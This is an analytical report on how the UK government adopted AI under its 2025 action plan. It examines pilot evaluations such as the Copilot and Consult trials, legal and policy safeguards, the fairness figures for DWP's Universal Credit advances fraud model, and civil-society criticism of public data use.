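That last step is also where a short trial is least informative. Suppose an AI system makes a fatal mistake once in every 10,000 scans. A trial of 5,000 scans would have about a 61% chance of finding no such mistake, which would make the system look safe. A cautious regulator might ask for a longer trial, but under the process in the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses, the government would decide whether to seek a permanent change in the law, and its ministers want that change quickly.

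## How does "scan, pilot, scale" work, and what did the pilots show?

Government departments can try AI on their own paperwork without waiting for Parliament to relax any rules. Clifford's method was "scan, pilot, scale", which meant finding uses of AI, testing them quickly, then spreading those that work. He asked for "robust evaluation" of the pilots. The government has since published some useful evaluations, but ministers' decisions about which tools to expand or close followed their findings only loosely.

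### From a problem to a national service

Recommendations 31 to 46 of the plan published by DSIT set out the method. The first step, scanning, means matching problems to technology. Each of the government's five missions, such as economic growth, would have an AI lead to look for problems that AI could solve. A central team would track what AI can do, and officials would meet suppliers to learn what they were about to release.

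Officials would then build a prototype or buy one through a quick procurement process. Clifford wanted them to have a safe place to experiment with data and models, and a standard way of deciding whether to build a tool, buy it or run a competition for it. Small pilots would get money easily and face more controls only as spending grew. Departments would evaluate the pilots and publish the results.

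Finally, a "scaling service" would give a few proven pilots central money and senior backing, and expand them up to national scale. National tenders could do the same for services split among many local bodies. Clifford's example was an NHS fund that gave £21 million to 12 imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, for AI that helps read scans. He also wanted departments to share code and publish results on an "AI Knowledge Hub".

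In the government response, DSIT agreed to all 16 recommendations. But it promised only to "scope" the faster procurement process, the scaling service and the national tenders, and to give an update in autumn 2025.

### Where a project can stop

The procurement process would have several stages, so a department could stop a project when it came up for more funding. The scaling service could also decline to take on a pilot. But Clifford did not specify what a pilot had to achieve at either point. He wrote of "successful" and "proven" pilots without setting a minimum accuracy, requiring a comparison with the existing way of working, or naming who would decide. He wanted supply contracts to include performance evaluations, but did not say what should happen after a bad one.

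Suppose a council tests a tool that drafts letters to its tenants. Staff like it and think it saves time, but one letter in 50 states the wrong rent. In a pilot of 500 letters, ten tenants get a wrong figure, and someone can phone them to correct it. If councils then use the tool to send a total of five million letters a year, 100,000 will be wrong. Whether the tool counts as proven after the pilot depends on whether anyone checked the letters or only asked the staff.

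### The Copilot trial

The evidence from the government's largest trial came mostly from asking staff who took part. The trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 staff in 12 organisations, including the Home Office and the tax authority, had licences from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The trial ended before the action plan came out, but ministers later relied on its results.

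Near the end, 7,115 users answered a survey in which they estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day, choosing from bands that ran from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The service took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day. Most users (82%) did not want to go back to working without Copilot, and 17% had noticed no clear time saving.

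The service did not report a comparison with staff who lacked Copilot. The people who answered were probably keener than average. Only 2% of them had never used the tool, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two measures differ, but the gap is large.

### What 26 minutes a day is worth

The Government Digital Service calculated that saving 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 days a year. That figure is consistent with an official working 225 days a year, seven and a half hours a day, who would save 97.5 hours, or 13 working days.

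The average saving of 13 days a year holds for all licence holders only if those who didn't answer the survey saved as much time as those who did. If the 12,885 who didn't answer saved nothing, the average falls to about 9 minutes a day, or less than five days a year. The true average is surely higher than that, but probably below 13 days.

A bigger problem is that those days may not represent extra work done. Say an official uses Copilot to draft a briefing in 10 minutes and thinks it would otherwise have taken 40. She reports in the survey that she saved half an hour. Her answer would be the same if the department gained nothing because her manager spent half an hour correcting Copilot's mistake, or because she spent the time on a second briefing that nobody needed.

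The service acknowledged that it could not identify how people had spent the time they saved. To measure output, it would have had to count finished work and check its quality, for example by counting the benefit claims a team decided correctly in a week. It could have assigned licences by lottery and compared teams with and without them.

Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, asked the Cabinet Office in a letter, *AI efficiencies* (2026), how the "curiously specific" figure of 26 minutes was calculated and how time savings would become benefits once the government had paid for licences, training and security. In June 2026 the science committee called the government's estimate of £45 billion in potential savings from digital technology "minister-led hype", according to WireByte's *UK Parliament Committee Criticizes Government's £45 Billion Digital Savings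 Claims* (2026).

### A closer look at the same tool

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, ran its own, more careful evaluation, published as *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. It asked participants to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. It analysed 300 diaries, 82% from volunteers.

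These were still people's own estimates, but the department counted time as lost if someone threw away what Copilot produced or did a task only because Copilot was there. These corrections cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. Drafting documents held up best, at 1.3 hours saved.

The department then watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5.

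| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

These rows are weak evidence about Copilot in general, because with so few people, one skilled analyst could have changed any of them. But the results for slides show the risk of measuring time alone, since the Copilot users finished much sooner but their slides were much less accurate.

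The department found no robust evidence that saving time had made staff more productive. Testing this was not a main aim, and the department collected little data on it, so it could have missed a real gain. It had not finished assessing value for money.

Its usage records are also hard to reconcile with the 26 minutes. Staff used Copilot for an average of 1.14 actions per working day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes to reach that figure. This is plausible for a summary of a long meeting but less so for an email, which saved about 12 minutes according to the diaries and a few seconds in the observed tasks. Microsoft was adding features during the trial, so neither evaluation is a reliable guide to what Copilot can save today.

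### Consult, the best-tested of the government's own tools

The government's Incubator for AI has built a set of tools called Humphrey. One of these, Consult, helps with public consultations, which can bring in thousands of written answers. Consult uses AI to draw up a list of themes and then labels each answer with the themes it contains. Officials can correct both the list and the labels.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the incubator's own test of the tool on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six Scottish officials checked Consult's labels. The incubator measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If Consult finds themes A and B in an answer and the official finds A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

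Consult scored 0.76 on average, while two human reviewers in an earlier test scored 0.81 when compared with each other. The Scottish officials left Consult's labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and their corrections barely affected the ranking of the themes, which policymakers mostly use. However, the officials saw Consult's labels before settling on their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

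Consult was much worse at flagging ideas that were missing from its list. It used the label "other" 47 times, while officials used it 793 times. Some of those 793 were mistakes or negative comments that fit no other label, but others were new themes that officials thought important. Consultations are partly meant to bring ministers ideas they haven't thought of, so this weakness is more serious than the overall score indicates.

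The officials wanted to be more confident in the labels before checking only a share of them. But in May 2025 a UK government press release announced that major consultations would soon use Consult without officials reviewing every response individually. According to Think Digital Partners' *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations* (2025), the tool was still on trial and would be evaluated further before final decisions on its rollout.

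A better evaluation followed when the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the water industry, had more than 50,000 responses to sort. It compared Consult with human reviewers on a sample, and the results supported its decision to use the tool, according to its *Interim summary of responses*. The UK government's October 2025 press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, who scored 0.74 against each other.

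This is good evidence because it compares the tool with the method it would replace. According to the release, Consult also agreed with at least one group of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison gives the tool an advantage, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one.

Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking them. At the Scottish officials' typical pace of 23 seconds per answer, the experts could have checked only about 3,400 answers one by one in that time, a small share of the total. The team read the stakeholders' responses in detail, but for everyone else's, the process relied heavily on the sample being fair.

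### The pilots that ministers closed

In January 2025 ministers singled out Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, as the pilot to scale. By May 2026 they had closed it, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). They also closed Medguard, which supported pharmacists, and two tools for officials: Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates, and Redbox, which summarised documents and drafted briefings.

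Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told MPs that the pilots had shown how AI could make work more efficient. But he said widely available products had overtaken several of them, and he wanted the engineers to work on "frontline big bets" in areas such as social housing and education. Parlex had come out with the rest of Humphrey in January 2025. In an entry for November 2025, about six months before the closure became public, the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* describes five pilots that tested Parlex and similar tools in government teams.

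Redbox had 5,330 users at its peak. According to the October 2025 press release, development would stop because companies such as Microsoft now offered similar tools, often within software deals that the government already had. That is a sensible reason not to build a rival. But the release supported it by repeating the self-reported figure that Copilot could save officials two weeks a year, even though the business department had published more doubtful findings two months earlier.

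The same department went on using its own version of Redbox, evidently still seeing a use for a tool that the centre considered obsolete. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) explain in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* that this version had changed a great deal over two years of work with users and the sensitive material they handle.

The method only works if some pilots end, and it is cheaper to close a tool with 5,000 users than one with 500,000. But the reasons Murray gave did not include a poor test result. Ministers had also started rolling out Humphrey before they knew which parts would last. In June 2025, four months before they gave up on Redbox, they planned to train all officials in England and Wales to use Humphrey, according to The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025).

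### Did evaluation come before scaling?

Evidence from pilots largely came before scaling for Consult, though the government announced wider use before the stronger of the two tests. This is less clear for Minute, which transcribes and summarises meetings. The incubator tried it with 400 users in 22 councils in July 2025. By January 2026 DSIT described it as scaled, with 1,000 officials in 22 councils, and another department was preparing it for every council. In its progress update, DSIT says Minute has reduced the time staff spend on meeting notes, but gives no figures for the time saved or for mistakes in the notes.

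Ministers set the timetable for a planning tool before any trial had taken place. In November 2025 DSIT invited bids for software to help councils decide planning applications and halve the time taken on the simplest ones. Its target was to have regional trials by May 2026, ready for national expansion in 2027. Officials could still stop after a bad trial, but they would miss a published target, and DSIT did not say what result would justify stopping.

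DSIT also announced in January 2026 that it had met 38 of the plan's 50 commitments. This figure counts government actions, such as opening a tender, and doesn't measure whether the tools work.

Some of the gaps were administrative. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) criticised DSIT for having no systematic way to gather lessons from pilots and found few examples of successful adoption at scale, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Murray promised to share the closed pilots' findings on the AI Knowledge Hub, which at least partly answers the criticism. But DSIT had delayed its framework for buying AI until September 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

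The government evaluated AI tools and was often frank about what it had failed to measure. The main thing missing was a rule for how the results should affect decisions. Except with Consult, ministers expanded or closed tools mainly because of cost, priority and what the market offered. Those can be good reasons, but they are not the "robust evaluation" that Clifford asked for.

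## What safeguards did fast adoption in government rely on, and did they work?

Clifford's chapter on adoption added few safeguards. He asked departments to evaluate pilots and set standards in supply contracts, and he wanted DSIT's digital team to help public bodies "move fast and learn things". Most of the protection for people affected by government AI came from guidance and general law.

One test of these safeguards predates the plan. Since 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to look for fraud in requests for benefit advances. The department kept using the model after finding that it flagged some groups much more often than others.

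### What departments had to follow

The Government Digital Service published an *AI Playbook* for officials in February 2025, a month after the action plan. Under its ten principles, officials should use AI lawfully and securely, understand its limits and keep "meaningful human control" at the right stages. The principles are not themselves legally binding.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools on a public website. Ministers introduced it in 2021 and made it mandatory for departments in 2024, through policy rather than law.

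| Safeguard | What it requires | Does it bind? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Playbook | Following ten principles | No | The organisation using the AI |
| ATRS | Publishing a record of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly | By government policy only | The Government Digital Service |
| Data-protection impact assessment | Assessing and reducing risks to people before any high-risk use of their data | Yes, in data protection law | The Information Commissioner's Office |
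| Public sector equality duty | Having "due regard" to equality, including the need to eliminate discrimination | Yes, under the Equality Act 2010 | The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the courts |
| Procurement terms | Whatever the contract says about quality, testing and audit | Yes, between buyer and supplier | The department buying the tool |
| Judicial review | Acting lawfully, rationally and fairly | Yes | The High Court, if someone brings a case |

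The legal duties can be effective. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Their data-protection assessment was deficient, and the court found a breach of the equality duty, without requiring proof that the software was biased, because the police had never properly checked it for bias by race or sex.

But the court could rule only because Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man who had seen the police van with the cameras, brought a case. Someone whose benefit request goes to an official for checking may not know that software was involved, and people must normally apply for judicial review within three months.

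Clifford suggested putting "contemplation" clauses in supplier contracts, which would make suppliers regularly consider and adopt newer technology. These would help a department avoid getting stuck with an outdated tool. But a new model can make different mistakes from the old one, and Clifford did not ask for a new evaluation after each change.

### Looser rules on automated decisions

Data protection law has separate rules for decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Previously, an organisation could make such a decision only if the person had explicitly consented, a contract required it or another law authorised it.

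The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that general ban with broad permission. Organisations can now make most of these decisions automatically if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide a human to reconsider it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

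Suppose a council wants software to refuse hardship grants based only on applicants' income and rent. Under the old rules, the council would have needed one of the three exceptions. It can now do this more easily, but must give refused applicants a way to challenge the decision. When the Public Accounts Committee asked how citizens could contest AI-assisted decisions, DSIT pointed to these rights, which were then in a bill.

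The rights apply only to solely automated decisions, so they don't cover cases that an official meaningfully reviews. That leaves out the most common arrangement in government, in which software picks out people for an official to examine.

### Old computers and missing records

In March 2025, the committee reported that 28% of central government's computer systems met DSIT's definition of "legacy" technology in 2024, for example because they could not be updated or their supplier no longer supported them. Of the 72 legacy systems the government had ranked as highest risk, 21 still had no funding for repairs.

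Old IT systems can make AI less safe as well as less useful. DSIT told the committee that government data was too often of poor quality and locked away in these systems. If a benefits record contains an old address, a fraud model may treat the mismatch as suspicious. Departments also lacked people who could spot such problems, since about half the civil service digital and data jobs advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

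The committee found only 33 ATRS records on the government's website in January 2025. DSIT agreed that there should be more, and promised to strengthen the "stick" of central controls on spending for high-risk AI. By April 2026 there were 125 records, 12 of them from DWP, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

That is a big improvement, but judging how well departments comply would also require knowing how many tools should have a record. Enforcement is also weak. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people can complain when a public body wrongly withholds something under the Freedom of Information Act, but have no such route for the ATRS, and she saw a risk of departments "marking their own homework".

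Later reviews found that the older problems persisted. In October 2025 the Public Accounts Committee still called ageing technology a "major challenge" to AI in government, Computer Weekly reported. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* concluded in June 2026 that the government was not meeting the information security standards needed to win public trust. It also found ministers "worryingly comfortable" with depending on a few large technology suppliers. That dependence weakens contract terms as a safeguard, because a department that cannot easily change supplier is less able to demand better testing.

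The National Audit Office's October 2026 report, *DWP's approach to innovation*, was more favourable to the department. It found that DWP had many of the right elements in place, including piloting ideas before expanding them, but needed to apply good practice more consistently.

### How the fraud model works

A Universal Credit advance is a repayable sum for people who cannot wait for their first regular benefit payment. The National Audit Office reported in 2020 that people had made about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims for advances in the 18 months after DWP put applications online. It valued them at £98 million to £147 million.

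DWP then introduced several controls, including the model. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its ATRS record, describes the process:

1. The model receives details of a new request and estimates the probability of fraud, using patterns it has learned from the outcomes of past requests.
2. If the risk is high, the request goes to an official. Some lower-risk requests go too, as a control group.
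3. The official reviews the evidence without seeing a risk score or knowing whether the model made the referral.
4. The official approves or refuses the advance. A refused claimant can appeal or apply again, and can still qualify for Universal Credit.

Hiding the model's role from officials is a good precaution, because an official who saw "high risk" on the screen might look harder for reasons to refuse the claim. But it also means the official cannot tell claimants whether the model picked them out.

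### What the fairness analysis measured

In July 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment covering requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025. It compared groups by how often the model flagged their requests and how often officials then refused the flagged requests. DWP counted a refusal as proof that the flag was correct.

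The results are ratios, so a figure of 2 means twice the rate in the comparison group. DWP called a difference "notable" if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Compared with | Rate of flagging | Rate of correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
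| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The most startling figure, 49.24, is one of the least reliable because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data. Most people that age get a pension instead of Universal Credit.

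The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of those flags were wrong. DWP did not publish the underlying rates, so this example applies the ratios to invented figures for the younger group. If the model flagged 100 of every 10,000 requests from the younger group and 20 of those flags were correct, it would flag 280 of every 10,000 from the older group and be right about 32. Roughly 248 honest people in the older group would face a check, compared with 80 in the younger group.

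The nationality result is harder to interpret. The model's flags were about as accurate for foreign nationals as for British ones, so they may have been equally justified for both groups. But if the invented starting figures applied to British nationals, about 183 honest foreign nationals would face a check for every 80 honest British ones.

Judging the model's accuracy by refusals could also hide bias. If officials refused a genuine request because the applicant's foreign documents looked unfamiliar, DWP would count the model's flag as correct. The model could then learn from that refusal when the department next trained it.

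DWP judged a result to be good when both ratios moved in the same direction, so it approved of the results for couples, whom the model flagged slightly less often than single people. But a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person. With the same invented figures, the model would flag 83 couples, four of them correctly and 79 wrongly.

The analysis does not support every accusation against the model. The Public Law Project had said, citing earlier evidence, that the model discriminated against disabled people. In the 2025 figures, the model flagged people who reported an illness much less often than others, although reporting an illness is not the same as being legally disabled.

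### The groups that DWP did not measure

DWP measured only one of the nine characteristics that the Equality Act protects, which was age. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about the other eight, and too few of the claimants flagged by the model had done so. DWP wanted a response rate of at least 70% because a smaller sample might be misleading.

That is a reasonable statistical rule, but it left the department unable to tell whether the model treated women, ethnic minorities or disabled people unfairly. In evidence to MPs quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International warned that DWP might have created systems that were "untestable for discrimination". DWP did more than South Wales Police, because it looked for bias where it had the data. But its analysis does not cover race or sex, and the court in the Bridges case expected a public body to take reasonable steps to check for bias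 on both.

DWP also said that nationality is "not a protected characteristic". This is at best misleading, because the Equality Act defines race to include nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department's own February 2024 analysis had found significant disparities for "all the protected characteristics analysed", including nationality.

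### Why the department kept the model

In its July 2025 assessment, DWP concluded that the model raised "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that it was reasonable and proportionate to keep using it. DWP admitted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups, and promised to retrain it and repeat the analysis.

DWP argued that it had to protect public money and that the alternatives were worse. Before it had the model and other data-driven controls, everyone who wanted an advance had to attend a face-to-face appointment. A targeted check spares most honest claimants that trouble. Claimants whom the model flags and an official approves get their money a median of one day later than people with no check. Some wait longer, and even a day can be serious for someone who cannot buy food.

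The department also said that the model was about three times better than random selection at finding fraud. Most of its flags could still be wrong. If one request in 20 were fraudulent, for example, about three of every 20 flags would be correct and the other 17 would fall on honest people.

The savings were small. In a December 2025 letter to MPs, DWP said that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by refusing about 7,000 requests, or about £700 per refusal. When Trendall's colleagues asked whether the savings exceeded the model's cost, the department did not clarify.

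According to the assessment, the model had helped to more than halve advances fraud. DWP estimated that this fraud fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 to between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. But those ranges overlap, and the department has no formal programme of random checks that would give a precise figure, according to Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). DWP told MPs that its other controls had prevented considerably more fraud than the model had caught directly. The model might also deter some fraudsters from applying, which a count of refusals would miss. Even so, the case for accepting the disparities is weaker than it looked in July 2025.

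### How the facts came out

A National Audit Office report in July 2022 first confirmed that DWP was using machine learning against Universal Credit fraud, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. The department had previously refused many freedom of information requests for details.

DWP carried out a fairness analysis in February 2024 but did not publish it. In its 2023–24 annual report, it said only that the results did not present "any immediate concerns", according to the Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity then obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The Guardian reported the findings in December 2024, a month before ministers launched the action plan.

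MPs on the Public Accounts Committee also pressed DWP, concluding that it had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and the department agreed to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The July 2025 assessment followed. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that DWP went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

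DWP published the model's ATRS record on 16 December 2025, more than a year after ministers had made such records mandatory. It withheld 17 entries, saying they could help criminals. This is reasonable for some entries, since a fraudster who knew which details raised the score could avoid them. It is less convincing for the entry on how complete and representative the training data was, which outsiders would need in order to judge whether the model was likely to be biased.

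### Does the government's defence hold up?

The government defends its safeguards by saying that people make the final decisions, controls tighten as projects grow, and officials have published guidance to follow. The fraud model is an imperfect test of these safeguards because DWP introduced it before the action plan and the Playbook. But the legal duties already applied, and the department says it followed its own governance rules throughout.

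Human decision-makers protect against wrongful refusals, especially when they don't know what the model predicted. But they cannot correct the selection of people to check, because the model makes it before they see the case. Even if an official approved every honest 60-year-old's request, the model would still send too many 60-year-olds for review. Because a human makes the decision, claimants also don't get the special rights to contest automated decisions, although they can use the ordinary appeals process.

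Clifford wanted staged controls that tighten as spending rises, but such controls don't depend on how many people a model affects. This model profiled about a million people in a year, according to Big Brother Watch. DSIT's promised controls on high-risk AI would suit it better if officials judged risk by the model's effect on claimants rather than its cost.

Published guidance eventually made the department more open. But people outside it had been asking for details for years, and they still could not appeal against the gaps in the ATRS record.

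The best independent support for DWP came in August 2026 from the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain. It visited the department, saw classified information and closed its inquiry satisfied that the safeguards were effective. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that nationality "or similar, is not a risk factor in the model".

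This makes deliberate targeting of foreigners unlikely, but it does not explain why the model flagged them more than twice as often. Other details, such as a short employment record in Britain, can be closely linked to nationality. The public also cannot check the classified evidence. The IMA drew some of its other assurance from DWP's own fairness assessment and the partly redacted ATRS record.

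DWP was still reluctant to give figures in October 2026, when an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister Lilian Greenwood replied that DWP did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally true, because the advances model sends requests to an official for review, not to an investigator. But the answer did not mention the model or give any of the rates.

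The following month, DWP was testing another model to help select existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department again said that staff would make all the decisions. An error could have greater consequences this time, because a review of an existing claim can affect someone's regular income, not just an advance.

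## What did civil-society and digital-rights groups say the plan left out?

Groups that campaign on privacy, equality and public data thought the action plan neglected the people AI affects. They argued that it overlooked harms AI was already causing and gave companies a say but not the public. They also feared that ministers would open medical records without patients' consent, treat safety mainly as preventing disasters, and spread AI through public services before people had a way to get mistakes corrected.

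Many of these arguments were older than the plan, so Clifford could have known about them when he wrote it. In June 2023 Liberty, Big Brother Watch, Open Rights Group, Connected by Data and others signed a joint statement, Statewatch's *UK government’s AI plans must uphold fundamental rights and democratic values*, which warned that Britain was falling behind because it had not banned certain uses of AI. A month later, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body funded by the Nuffield Foundation, made 18 recommendations in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), including an ombudsman for people harmed by AI.

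The first responses to the plan itself were friendlier. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which promotes better use of data, had advised on the plan in the summer of 2024 and was pleased that it included some of the ODI's ideas. The ODI also listed several gaps, including public oversight, funding and standards for data quality.

### Harms that had already happened

In the plan DSIT published, Clifford listed police work among his "great examples" of AI in use. He wrote that forces across the country were already "responsibly" deploying automated threat detection, but cited nothing to show that they were doing so responsibly.

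Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had given a very different account shortly before the plan came out. In *Labour's Data Bill could open the floodgates to AI*, she wrote that the NHS used opaque algorithms to help decide whom to offer an organ transplant, and that some police forces used AI to decide whom to stop or prosecute. She also mentioned software that flags people as possible fraudsters and the formula that lowered thousands of A-level grades.

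These examples vary in strength. The exam regulator's formula, which ministers abandoned in August 2020, was a statistical calculation and is weak evidence about modern AI, although it shows how one bad system can affect a whole year group at once. The NHS needs some method for allocating scarce organs, so using an algorithm isn't a harm in itself. The best evidence comes from the government's own records and the courts, including the welfare department's figures on its fraud model and the ruling against South Wales Police over facial recognition.

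The law also had a gap on facial recognition. In July 2024, campaigners wrote to Peter Kyle and the home secretary that no British law mentioned the technology, according to Statewatch's report on the letter, *UK*. The police relied on general law, and Clifford proposed no rules specific to facial recognition.

Neither side could say how common such harms were. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI in the public sector* found little empirical evidence about how public bodies were using AI. The best evidence it cited was a National Audit Office survey in which 37% of bodies said they were already using it. Without better records, neither Clifford nor the campaigners could show whether police use was generally responsible or harmful.

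The plan did tell ministers to consider the interests of marginalised groups. The UK government later went further in its roadmap for digital government, conceding that carelessly designed AI could create "new barriers for people who are already disadvantaged". It proposed to address this by investing in digital foundations, data and skills. That investment may prevent some mistakes, but it won't help claimants find out when one has been made.

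MPs and peers took the complaint more seriously. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called Carlo and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute as witnesses. The chair promised evidence on how AI was "already impacting human rights in the UK today", according to a UK Parliament transcript. In its September 2026 report, the committee found the law patchy and confused.

### Who had a say

In recommendation 33, Clifford asked for "two-way partnerships" with AI suppliers, so that officials could influence what companies built next. He also wanted "AI Sector Champions" to draw up adoption plans with industry. In the government response, DSIT added an AI Energy Council of energy and AI industry leaders.

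Clifford asked officials to consider users' needs "from the outset", but he did not propose similar partnerships with patients, tenants or benefit claimants. The ODI noticed the same omission in the plans for the National Data Library, which would give researchers and companies access to public-sector data. It found too little detail on how users would shape the library, and no arrangement for combining technical safeguards with public oversight.

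This matters because suppliers and users know different things. Suppose a council buys software that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency. The supplier can explain how well it sorts written requests. Tenants might point out that people with poor English often describe a serious leak in three or four words, so the software could mistake it for a minor one. Officials who met only the supplier might not learn this until an unrepaired leak had brought down a ceiling.

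Civil society had some say, since the ODI contributed before Clifford finished. But the ODI offers expertise in data and does not represent the people AI affects. ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK’s strategic approach to AI*, a policy brief from the University of Cambridge, describes almost a decade of public dialogues in which people consistently told researchers they wanted AI that would improve health, strengthen communities and support democracy. It concludes that neither the technology nor government policy had been well connected to those needs, but that the plan could help. Another dialogue would probably achieve little unless somebody in government had to respond to what people said.

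Some campaigners saw the companies' access as favouritism. The Citizens' *Starmer’s race to AI-fy public services* (2025) dated the government's "union" with the technology industry to Starmer's acceptance of Clifford's recommendations. In Open Rights Group's *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, the group's director, Jim Killock, accused ministers of putting "the interests of Big Tech" ahead of the public's. Governments have to talk to their suppliers, so meetings alone don't prove favouritism. The group's more concrete complaint was that departments risked being locked into contracts with a few large American companies.

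Clifford shared that worry to some extent. He wanted public research computers to use several hardware suppliers, to avoid "vendor lock-in", and he wanted national tenders that would attract new companies. The campaigners were still pressing the point in July 2026, after Burnham took office. Open Rights Group and the Good Law Project were among the organisations that signed ARTICLE 19's *Letter to PM Burnham* (2026). They argued that fair competition was essential to long-term growth, and asked to discuss how to turn their ideas into policy.

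The government did offer the public a limited role in decisions about health data. Its July 2025 plan for the NHS included working with members of the public on agreements to ensure the health service got value from sharing data, according to Understanding Patient Data, which follows policy on patient records. This would give people some influence over what the NHS receives in return for the data, but not necessarily over whether companies should have it.

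### Public data and medical records

Clifford asked the government to open at least five public datasets. He also wanted it to attract researchers and startups by offering them computing power and exclusive access to data. DSIT later said it would explore giving "high-potential data sets" to companies it chose as partners.

Journalists asked Starmer at the launch whether private firms would be able to use health data commercially. He said it was "important we keep control of that data", but that he did not think the country should be defensive about using it, according to Digital Health's *Government announces AI Action Plan including health data library* (2025).

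Much public data, such as weather records and maps, raises no question of consent. For more sensitive data, Clifford told ministers to weigh privacy, ethics, data protection and public trust. He also suggested synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. DSIT promised "strong privacy-preserving safeguards". But Clifford did not mention consent or patients' right to opt out when he discussed public data.

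This omission was notable given the history of attempts to use NHS data. Milne (2025) warned in *Government needs to show that its AI plan can be trusted* that these had at times been "close to disastrous". The best-known attempt was care.data, a scheme to collect GP records centrally. The NHS abandoned it in 2016 after a public outcry.

The campaign group medConfidential proposed that every use of patients' data should be "consensual, safe, and transparent". In England, patients can use the National Data Opt-Out to stop the NHS using their confidential information for research and planning. In March 2025, medConfidential's *Ahead of the 10 year plan* examined eight regional computer systems that hold NHS data for researchers. It found that five respected the opt-out and one, covering Thames Valley and Surrey, ignored it. London had not said what it did, and the position in Kent, Medway and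 Sussex was unclear.

NHS policy does not apply the opt-out to data that no longer identifies anyone, so ignoring the opt-out is not necessarily unlawful. The argument is therefore largely about whether removing names is enough to prevent people from being identified.

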